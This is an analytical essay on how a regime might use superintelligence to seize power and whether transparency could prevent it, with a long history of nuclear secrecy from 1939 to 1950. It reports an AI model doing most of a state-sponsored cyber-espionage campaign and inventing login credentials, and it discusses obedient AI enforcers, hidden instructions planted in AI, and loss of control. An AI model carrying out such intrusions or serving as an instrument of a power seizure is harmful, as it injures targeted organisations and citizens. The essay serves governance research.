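# Authoritarian misuse of superintelligence, and whether transparency can prevent a seizure of power

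## How a regime could use superintelligence to take power, and what transparency means

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one, though companies and governments are competing to build it. Researchers in AI governance have begun to ask what would happen if an authoritarian government, or elected leaders turning authoritarian, controlled it. They fear a power seizure, meaning control over a state, or over other states, that existing checks and rivals can no longer undo. One proposed safeguard is transparency, which means making facts about AI development visible to a named audience, such as a regulator, a rival state or the public. Supporters hope that visible preparations would alert the people able to resist, and that a ruler who expected exposure might not try. Critics reply that disclosure can also help the regime,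 speed up a race or provoke an attack on whoever seems to be ahead. Whether transparency would work depends heavily on how the regime would seize power, which it could do by two quite different routes.

### Domination of other states

A government that wanted to rule beyond its borders would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and anything else that matters, large enough to overcome all rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this advantage is relative to what others have, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten to ruin its rivals, but it cannot make them obey, and it remains open to retaliation. A dominant state might have to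 be safe from every existing form of attack and from those not yet invented.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains where such a lead could come from. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Forethought estimates that if current trends held until AI research effort matched the human total, AI research effort would then be growing at least 25-fold a year. Much of it could go into improving AI itself, a feedback loop usually called an intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress would then fit into a decade. A state that had the process to itself for even a year or two might develop weapons that no other state could counter. With a truly effective missile defence, for instance, a nuclear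 power could strike first without fear of retaliation. Transparency would not necessarily reduce this danger, since a government that saw a rival close to such a defence would have a reason to attack before the rival finished it.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a way to dominate that involves no attack at all. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, output buys more labour, which makes more output, and the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

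$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start, $k$ is a constant, and the growth rate at any moment is $kY$. Take two countries on this path, one of which starts at twice the size of the other. By the time the larger has multiplied its output tenfold, the smaller has not quite doubled, and a lead of two to one has become a lead of eleven to one.

The simple version leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more or less as one bloc, so a leader with a quarter of world output, roughly the present American share, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded with each other. It would need more than half of world output. Forethought considers that plausible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies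 together already produce more than half.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the frontier can imitate what the leader had to discover, sometimes from very little information. Forethought notes that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph of performance against the computing power spent on answering made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It can imagine such an effort if, for example, a small group has staged a coup and runs the country through obedient AI. That group would need secrecy for economic reasons, whether or not it also wanted to avoid alarm. If its methods were published, other countries could copy them, which would hurt the group even if nobody deliberately resisted it. Likewise, if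 a democracy were in the lead, publishing its methods would help authoritarian countries keep up.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy it, and their hardware. Wide deployment yields experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times under widely varying assumptions. In some runs, imitation and the friction of building new capital wear down the early lead. In others, the feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance, which can happen even without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can replace human labour entirely, and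 assumes that it works reliably and stays under control. His results show that lasting dominance is a real possibility under those conditions, but they do not measure how likely the conditions are.

### Permanent control at home

A regime that wants to end opposition at home needs a lead over its own population, but not over other countries. A government well behind the frontier could therefore attempt it with technology it had bought, copied or downloaded.

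Rulers' need for other people has so far been an obstacle to seizing power. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, names three groups dictators have depended on: workers who produce, enforcers who obey and informants who watch. The essay offers an argument rather than data.

Rulers depend on workers, whose output pays for the army, the police and the favours that keep allies loyal. This gives workers who can strike or leave some power over a ruler. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, the ruler would still have revenue whether or not the population cooperated. Forethought adds that most income would then come from capital and land, so people without either would find it hard to regain influence by working.

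Enforcers have families, communities and moral limits, and at some point they may refuse to shoot. Officials can also resist less openly. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Gultasli's interview with him for the European Center for Populism Studies, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes officials who question the legality of an order for mass surveillance or carry it out slowly. He worries that a government could instead command "legions" of AI workers built for complete obedience. An automated army and police force would be just as obedient when ordered to use violence. A ruler with both the AI workers and the automated forces could do without most of the coalition of supporters that, as Forethought observes, even dictators now need and that sometimes overthrows them.

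Watching an entire population takes more informants than a ruler can trust, and someone must watch the informants too. Software that can track conversations, faces and movements across a whole country would ease both problems, and it could identify dissenters before they find one another.

A regime without any of the three dependencies might also last far longer than earlier ones, because it would rely on AI systems that can be copied unchanged instead of supporters who change their minds and die. Forethought compares this to how scriptures and constitutions have preserved institutions for centuries. Elected leaders as well as dictators could begin building such a regime, and research on AI-enabled coups examines how elected leaders might do so.

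Replacing human enforcers with machines works only if the machines obey, and there is no agreed method for making very advanced AI do so. A ruler who dismissed his soldiers too early might lose control of the country to the software, or to whoever had planted a hidden instruction in it. Foreign enemies could also try to take over an automated army by cyberattack, which is harder to do to a human one.

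Whether AI would favour the state over society is also debatable. The LessWrong essay supposes that AI strengthens a government's means of control more than its citizens' means of resistance, whereas printing and firearms gave power to both. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) are less sure which side would gain. They start from the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the idea that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong enough to check each other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan" with unprecedented surveillance, or towards an "absent Leviathan" if private groups with their own AGI eroded the state's authority. Much would depend on who held the most capable systems, and the essay claims a built-in advantage for the state without giving an argument on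 that point.

### What states do with AI now

Few studies have measured how authoritarian states use AI, and the most detailed one here is several years old. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines facial recognition in China. The four economists collected 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other public security bodies bought from these firms in about 28,000 of the contracts. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

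The economists first asked whether unrest leads officials to buy AI. In a given prefecture (the level of government below the province), one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter was associated with about 0.20 standard deviations more police purchases of AI in the next. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so they repeated the estimate using only the part of unrest that weather could predict, given whether protests were happening elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, which suggests that they meant to use the software.

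It is harder to establish whether the purchases work. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a plain comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much weather that favours protest raised unrest in places with larger and smaller stocks of police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that well-run prefectures simply buy more technology and have fewer protests. The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and in two of the four versions it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

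A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers and assigned a larger share of recruits to desks instead of patrols. This slightly shifts a dictator's dependence from enforcers to machines, though people still read the output. Within two years of a first contract from a prefecture with recent high unrest, a firm supplying the technology had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and many of these were for commercial customers. Its likelihood of starting to export tripled, so government spending on repression at home was funding products that other governments could buy.

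Beraja and colleagues claim only that some of the Chinese state's coercive capacity now comes from AI, not that the country's political stability rests mainly on it. Their unrest data depend on news from a country whose media the state controls. They reply that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia look very similar. A remaining weakness is that prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so the stock of AI, unlike the weather, was not random.

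More recent findings come largely from AI companies that have caught states, or people who seem to work for them, using their models. In *Disrupting Malicious Uses of Our Models*, OpenAI (2025) reported banning accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and draft sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media for talk of protests in Western countries. Other accounts used it to write Spanish-language articles hostile to the United States, some of which Latin American news outlets published. In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributed an operation against roughly thirty companies and government agencies to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though it at times invented login credentials. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Outsiders cannot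 check the logs behind either company's report.

The tools have since improved. In the interview with Gultasli, Davidson points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company trained for software engineering but which turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. This is evidence of what a state could do with such a model, but not evidence that any state has done it. Democracies have an interest in these systems too. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* notes that Anthropic and Meta signed deals in 2024 that gave American intelligence and defence agencies access to their models.

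None of this is close to superintelligence. Facial recognition picks faces out of a crowd, but officers decide what to do about them, and people had to choose the espionage campaign's targets. China still has very large numbers of workers, police and informants. The present evidence supports a much narrower claim, that governments buy AI for political control when they feel threatened and that at least one kind seems to help.

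Forecasts of how soon that could change vary widely. Davidson told Gultasli that he saw perhaps a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. His colleagues at Forethought wrote in March 2025 of a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. In a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they answered in 2023, so the estimate may be out of date. Experts also disagree about the effects. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect even AGI to speed up growth very much. Bullock and colleagues saw few signs of a slowdown in AI progress but stressed how long organisations take to put a new capability to use, a delay that would also apply to a police ministry.

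### What a developer can disclose, to whom and when

Transparency can mean anything from sending a regulator a confidential letter to releasing a whole model on the internet. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". When the article appeared in 2017, the leading laboratories published papers and sometimes code. Bostrom noted that they could go much further and put always-on webcams and microphones in their offices, so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but was warier of openness about code, science and possibly capability, which might make the race to develop AI closer.

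To prevent a seizure of power, it helps to ask what a developer discloses, to whom, and how soon. Some disclosures give away much more than others. One sentence can reveal that a capability exists, and that may be all a potential victim needs to know, although, as with the o1 graph, news of success alone can guide imitators. Safety results let outsiders judge how a system behaves under test, and a statement of goals lets them compare what the system's owners do with what they promised. Methods are more sensitive, since unpublished ways of making training cheaper or better are part of any developer's lead. The model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most sensitive, because anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model, and a developer cannot take them back after publishing them.

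Compute, meaning the chips and processing time used for AI, is unusually hard to hide completely. Data centres take months or years to build, and Davidson says in Gultasli's interview that American communities already organise against them. But a company could improve its algorithms on the same chips without any outward sign. Outsiders who count data centres may therefore be able to estimate fairly well how much AI a state can run, but not how capable that AI is.

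*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states publish their alignment methods (the techniques that make AI do what its developers intend), including code, training procedures and tests, but keep their capabilities secret. According to the essay, alignment methods give no advantage over other nations and help only against loss of control, though some also make models more capable. The essay proposes that developers redact the parts that do so where they can.

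But the essay does not address how publication could also help a dictator. Its account of dictatorship depends on machines that obey, and a dictator with an automated police force would lack a reliable way to make them obey. Publishing one might lower the risk that anyone loses control of AI, but it might also remove one of the few remaining reasons for a regime to keep relying on soldiers. Tests that expose hidden loyalties or deceptive behaviour seem safer to share than training procedures that produce obedience, though the two may be hard to separate.

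The value of a disclosure can depend on who receives it. An inspector under a duty of confidence may examine a model's training records and report only whether its owners have kept their promises. A rival state could use the same records to build a similar model, and could use the location and layout of a data centre to plan an attack. The public can do little with technical detail but may need to know who has the right to command a system. Timing matters as much as audience. Bostrom's shorthand for openness is release into the public domain continuously and as promptly as is practicable, but a developer might instead report on a model months after putting it to work inside the company.

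### From disclosure to deterrence

Transparency can stop a power seizure only if someone outside the regime sees the attempt in time, believes what they see, and can respond with consequences the regime wants to avoid. The regime must also expect all this beforehand. If any of these conditions fails, the disclosure may still be useful to historians or later prosecutors, but a ruler has no reason to fear it.

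An attempt to seize power is hardest to detect when AI progress comes from software. Speaking to Gultasli, Davidson describes a company that keeps its best systems for internal research, either because that is the fastest way to build better ones or because the systems are too dangerous to sell. Perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people would then know what systems existed.

There may also be little time to respond. Sytsma finds that a follower who acts while the economic gap is small gets substantially more for the effort than one who waits, and that a lead from an intelligence explosion is generally hard to reverse once established. Davidson can imagine ten years of AI progress happening in one year, while legislatures already take months or years to pass an ordinary law. An annual report would be of little use at that speed. Observers would need to know which early signs call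 for action, and governments would need to agree in advance on what to do.

People may not believe a warning even when they receive it. Davidson says that people close to the AI companies around San Francisco almost take an intelligence explosion for granted, while very few people elsewhere are aware of the idea. A parliament could mistake a true warning for salesmanship. A government can also exaggerate its progress to frighten rivals or understate it to keep them calm, so others will have little reason to believe its announcements unless they can check them.

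Finally, someone has to respond to what is disclosed, and who can do so depends on the route to power. If a state seeks to dominate others, the response must come from people who are mostly outside its reach, such as rival governments with armies, allies who can refuse to trade, and suppliers who can withhold chips. They keep that power until the state's lead becomes decisive. If a ruler seeks permanent control at home, the response would have to come largely from workers who can stop working and officials who can refuse orders, the same people AI would replace. Early in that process, disclosure reaches a population the ruler still needs. By the time AI has replaced them, people may know exactly what has happened but be unable to stop the ruler by withholding their work or cooperation.

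## Nuclear secrecy and the call for openness, 1939 to 1950

Early in 1939 a few physicists had to decide whether to publish results that might help a dictatorship build a new weapon. Chemists in Berlin had just used neutrons, the uncharged particles in atoms, to split the uranium nucleus, a process physicists named fission. Nobody yet knew whether fission released more neutrons. If it did, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

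### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone had found an element that could sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts that Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists working on dangerous questions show their results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. In January 1939 he approached Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy for Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely possibility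 and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, that a chain reaction might lead to very dangerous bombs. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restriction. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

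The Columbia physicists had also found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to hold them back. Once the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released. He also thought the French would have to agree to withhold their results, because otherwise the Americans could read French work without sharing their own.

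Szilard's circle cabled a fuller proposal to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

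The French refused within about a week. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but Weart also lists practical reasons. An inaccurate American news release had made it seem that the main facts were already out. The pact appeared to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. If others broke it, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected power stations long before bombs, and they doubted that four countries could share papers without Germany and the Soviet Union obtaining them.

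On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries. The article had therefore alerted a democracy and a dictatorship at the same time, shortly before they went to war with each other, which is hard to avoid when research appears in a journal that anyone can read.

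American physicists went on publishing for another year. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold another. Turner had not realised that his paper described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route because they had not seen its connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and proposed that a committee read every paper on fission before publication. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few people and eventually print them with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, and no government official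 had taken part. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit as the German army pursued the defeated French that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. He agreed only when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, made the same request.

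Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the corresponding measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They placed a neutron source inside a sphere of Siemens graphite and measured the diffusion length, $L$, which indicates how far neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give the formula that both sides used:

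$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ measures how readily an atom absorbs a neutron, $\sigma_s$ measures how readily it scatters one, and $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume. Bothe's diffusion length of 36 centimetres gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns. He burned some of the graphite, tested the ash and attributed 1.7 millibarns to impurities, which left about 7.5 for carbon, with an uncertainty of 1. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction could grow if carbon's absorption was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator. A German Army review reached the same conclusion in February 1942, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water but never obtained enough of it.

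Bothe's figure for carbon was more than twice the true value of about 3.2. His graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The ash test missed it because much of the boron escapes when graphite burns. Weart thinks that if Fermi's value had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". *Piles of piles* (2020), which compares the wartime reactor experiments of several countries, also describes Bothe's result as having profound consequences for the German programme. On this view, Pegram's request was among the most valuable acts of secrecy of the war.

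Park and colleagues dispute this with strong documentary evidence. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, long before the Army decided against graphite. The Army's reviewers accepted that carbon probably absorbed fewer neutrons than Bothe's figure implied, but they rejected graphite on the ground that nobody could make it any purer. The Americans succeeded because a small Pennsylvania manufacturer had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for good graphite. With modern corrections, the graphite in Fermi's reactor of December 1942 had an absorption cross-section of 4.1 millibarns, compared with 7.7 for the Siemens graphite. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke.

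Fermi's secret number was also partly a mistake. He had obtained 3.0 millibarns from commercial graphite that actually absorbed over 5, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, had already predicted 3 from theory. Publication would have confirmed Heisenberg's prediction for the Germans and pointed Bothe to impurities, which Hanle was about to find without American help, but it would not have given them the coke.

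One piece of contrary evidence is that a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that his factory could have supplied purer graphite at any time, if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of heating the graphite to higher temperatures, which drives off most minerals but leaves the boron. Had the Americans published their figure in 1940, it might still have encouraged the Germans to search harder while they had more time and money. But the case that secrecy about one number kept Hitler from a reactor now looks weak, and the shortage of materials explains more. German secrecy may also have hurt the German project, because the Army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly what Hanle had found.

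### Flerov and the spies

By the middle of 1940 American physicists had stopped publishing their nuclear results to keep them secret, but outsiders could see that the articles had stopped. According to Scientific Russia's short biographical notice *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed this in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

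The story shows how a sudden silence can reveal a project, though Flerov's letter was not the Soviet government's only warning. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov had already asked for military work on uranium, relying on research papers published mostly abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, so his inference mattered partly because spies could check it.

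Those spies were a much greater failure of secrecy than the empty journals. Ten months before Hiroshima, Boris Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, reported on his service's continuing efforts to learn about uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, notes that Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviets the design of the weapon dropped on Nagasaki. They acted from ideology and thought an American monopoly too dangerous. Soviet designers had their own ideas but tested the American design first because they feared execution if the first test failed.

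The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, stayed hidden from most Americans while officials in the Soviet Union, its main rival, were reading about it. Anyone proposing a secret AI project should expect similar leaks, especially if some staff believe that no single government should have the technology to itself.

### The Smyth Report

The United States published an official account of the Manhattan Project on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the book to show thousands of returning workers exactly how much they could say. His foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Groves also wanted the book to name more scientists,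 because he feared that people who felt they had received too little credit would give away secrets while trying to get more.

*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces what censors removed from the report's chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They let through basic nuclear physics but cut the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and everything about implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives used in the Nagasaki bomb. The plutonium works at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, received two paragraphs. Groves's test for releasing information was whether an average scientist could do the work without special supplies, and the physics passed because others could rediscover it.

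The Princeton Alumni Weekly article *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading" because it made the bomb look like a triumph of physics when engineering was the harder part. Von Hippel wrote to the magazine to object that the information was accurate and that the omissions followed from a judgement about what anyone could keep secret. The two positions are compatible, since an accurate book can still leave readers with a false idea of where the difficulty lies.

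Soviet publishers quickly issued a faithful translation of the book. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared it with the American originals and noticed a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The Americans had printed the sentence in August 1945 and deleted it from the Princeton edition a month later. The Russian translators seem to have worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they included the sentence. Someone had evidently compared the two American versions, and would have learned from the deletion which fact the Americans regretted publishing.

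According to a Shepherd Express review of his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the historian Michael Gordin concludes that American publications gave a highly organised state a general blueprint but not enough information to build a bomb. That seems right. Knowing which methods had worked would spare a follower some expensive dead ends, and a government can give a published book to every engineer without exposing a spy. But Stalin's government also had Fuchs and Hall, who provided what the censors had cut. The publications were probably more useful to countries that had no such spies. Nobody has shown how many months they saved the Soviet Union, and an estimate would have to separate their effect from that of espionage.

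US legislators could debate who should control atomic technology only once they knew it existed. By October 1945 Congress was considering a military-backed bill to regulate atomic energy, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that favoured civilian control.

The American government knew much less about the Soviet project, because the Soviet Union had disclosed almost nothing, while the United States had published a book about its own programme and unwillingly supplied the rest. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers.

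### Bohr's open world

Bohr had wanted to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before anyone used it. He proposed this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, but both leaders kept the secret (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Bohr expected an arms race after the war and thought only international control could prevent it. He believed this would require a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security and cooperation among scientists, whose personal ties across borders he hoped to use. He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or dispose of existing weapons.

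Merkulov's letter weakens the most obvious objection to Bohr's proposal. Soviet intelligence was already collecting information about the project in 1944, so an official announcement would have given away less than the Americans supposed. They might have gained some trust by telling Stalin what he would otherwise learn from spies. It is much harder to say whether Stalin would have been open in return.

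In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, made a more limited proposal to share scientific information with all countries but keep manufacturing and military details secret. They estimated that other countries could catch up within four years and warned that excessive secrecy might cause a race with the Soviet Union.

Bohr returned to the subject in an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, when both powers had the bomb. He called for an "open world" in which every country would let others learn about conditions and technical work inside its borders, including its weapons. He reasoned that governments could not trust one another's promises while each could hide what it was doing. But the proposal would have been much harder for Stalin to accept than for Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor. Free movement of people and information would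 have made American generals uncomfortable, but it would have threatened the system by which the party ruled the Soviet Union. A regime that depends on secrecy at home may refuse openness even if it has no plan to attack anyone.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

The most detailed American plan for international control came in March 1946 from a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. Dean Acheson of the State Department and the public administrator David Lilienthal oversaw the work, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants started from the premise that inspection alone would not be enough. A factory that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended.

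The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. National governments could operate only safer facilities, under its licence and inspection. This would have made violations much easier to detect, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant in national hands would break the agreement, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also do its own research, because people who only inspected might not know enough to recognise new threats. Its plants would be spread among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Other governments would see a breach and have time to respond.

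The consultants wrongly assumed that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is impossible.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version in June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His version left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would keep its bombs during the early stages and could withdraw without losing much if it disliked what followed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

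A survey of this kind is an early example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections that can prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy needs to attack. The Soviet Union would have shown its mines and plants to the only country that had atomic bombs, and received nothing comparable in exchange. Within days its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, with disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have disarmed before it could be sure that nobody was secretly building a bomb.

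In December ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. The two governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 Washington had lost any hope of agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Moscow also hoped to learn about the American programme. Neither government paused its work on weapons. Historians know much less about Soviet deliberations than about American ones, so it remains uncertain whether a fairer sequence of steps would have changed Stalin's mind, though it would at least have removed a good reason to refuse.

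### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because people recognised the technology as powerful as soon as they learned of it, rival states raced to develop it, and governments had to make policy while its effects were uncertain and the science was changing quickly. They also warn that it is a single case, and that different chance events or a different president might have changed the outcome. They therefore put more weight on how people reasoned at each stage than on the plan's failure.

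Several of the differences they list make AI harder to control. States owned early nuclear technology, while private companies do most AI development and already sell AI products throughout the economy. Governments could restrict uranium without disturbing much else. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and no similar plateau is visible for AI. A government that believed each further advance would add to its power would have more to lose by sharing its lead than Truman did. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, whereas the dangers of AI may still be largely theoretical when governments have to decide.

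They also considered AI research more public and international than nuclear research had been. That was fair in 2021, but it is less true of a company that keeps its best systems for internal use, as Tom Davidson described to Gultasli. Rivals could still make Flerov's inference about such a company if they noticed that it had stopped publishing on a subject it used to discuss.

Theft may matter more with AI than it did with the bomb. After Fuchs and Hall delivered the bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A state that stole a model's weights would need only the computers to run it. Withholding physical inputs might therefore delay a rival more than withholding knowledge, as with the German shortage of coke, but this would not help against a state that already had the chips.

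*Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends making it politically easier for them to surrender authority. This explanation fits the quarrel over the veto but leaves out the order of the plan's steps. An AI agreement that began by mapping one side's data centres, while the other kept its most capable models running, would repeat Baruch's mistake even if both sides were willing to give up some sovereignty.

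Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The nuclear precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer's group had designed. Some governments later hid entire programmes from its inspectors.

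## The missile gap and satellite reconnaissance, 1955 to 1962

Five years after Bohr's open letter, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a narrower kind of openness, which covered only armed forces and aimed only to prevent surprise attack. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that neither had to trust the blueprints. The plan, known as Open Skies, required no disarmament or international authority.

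### The Soviet refusal

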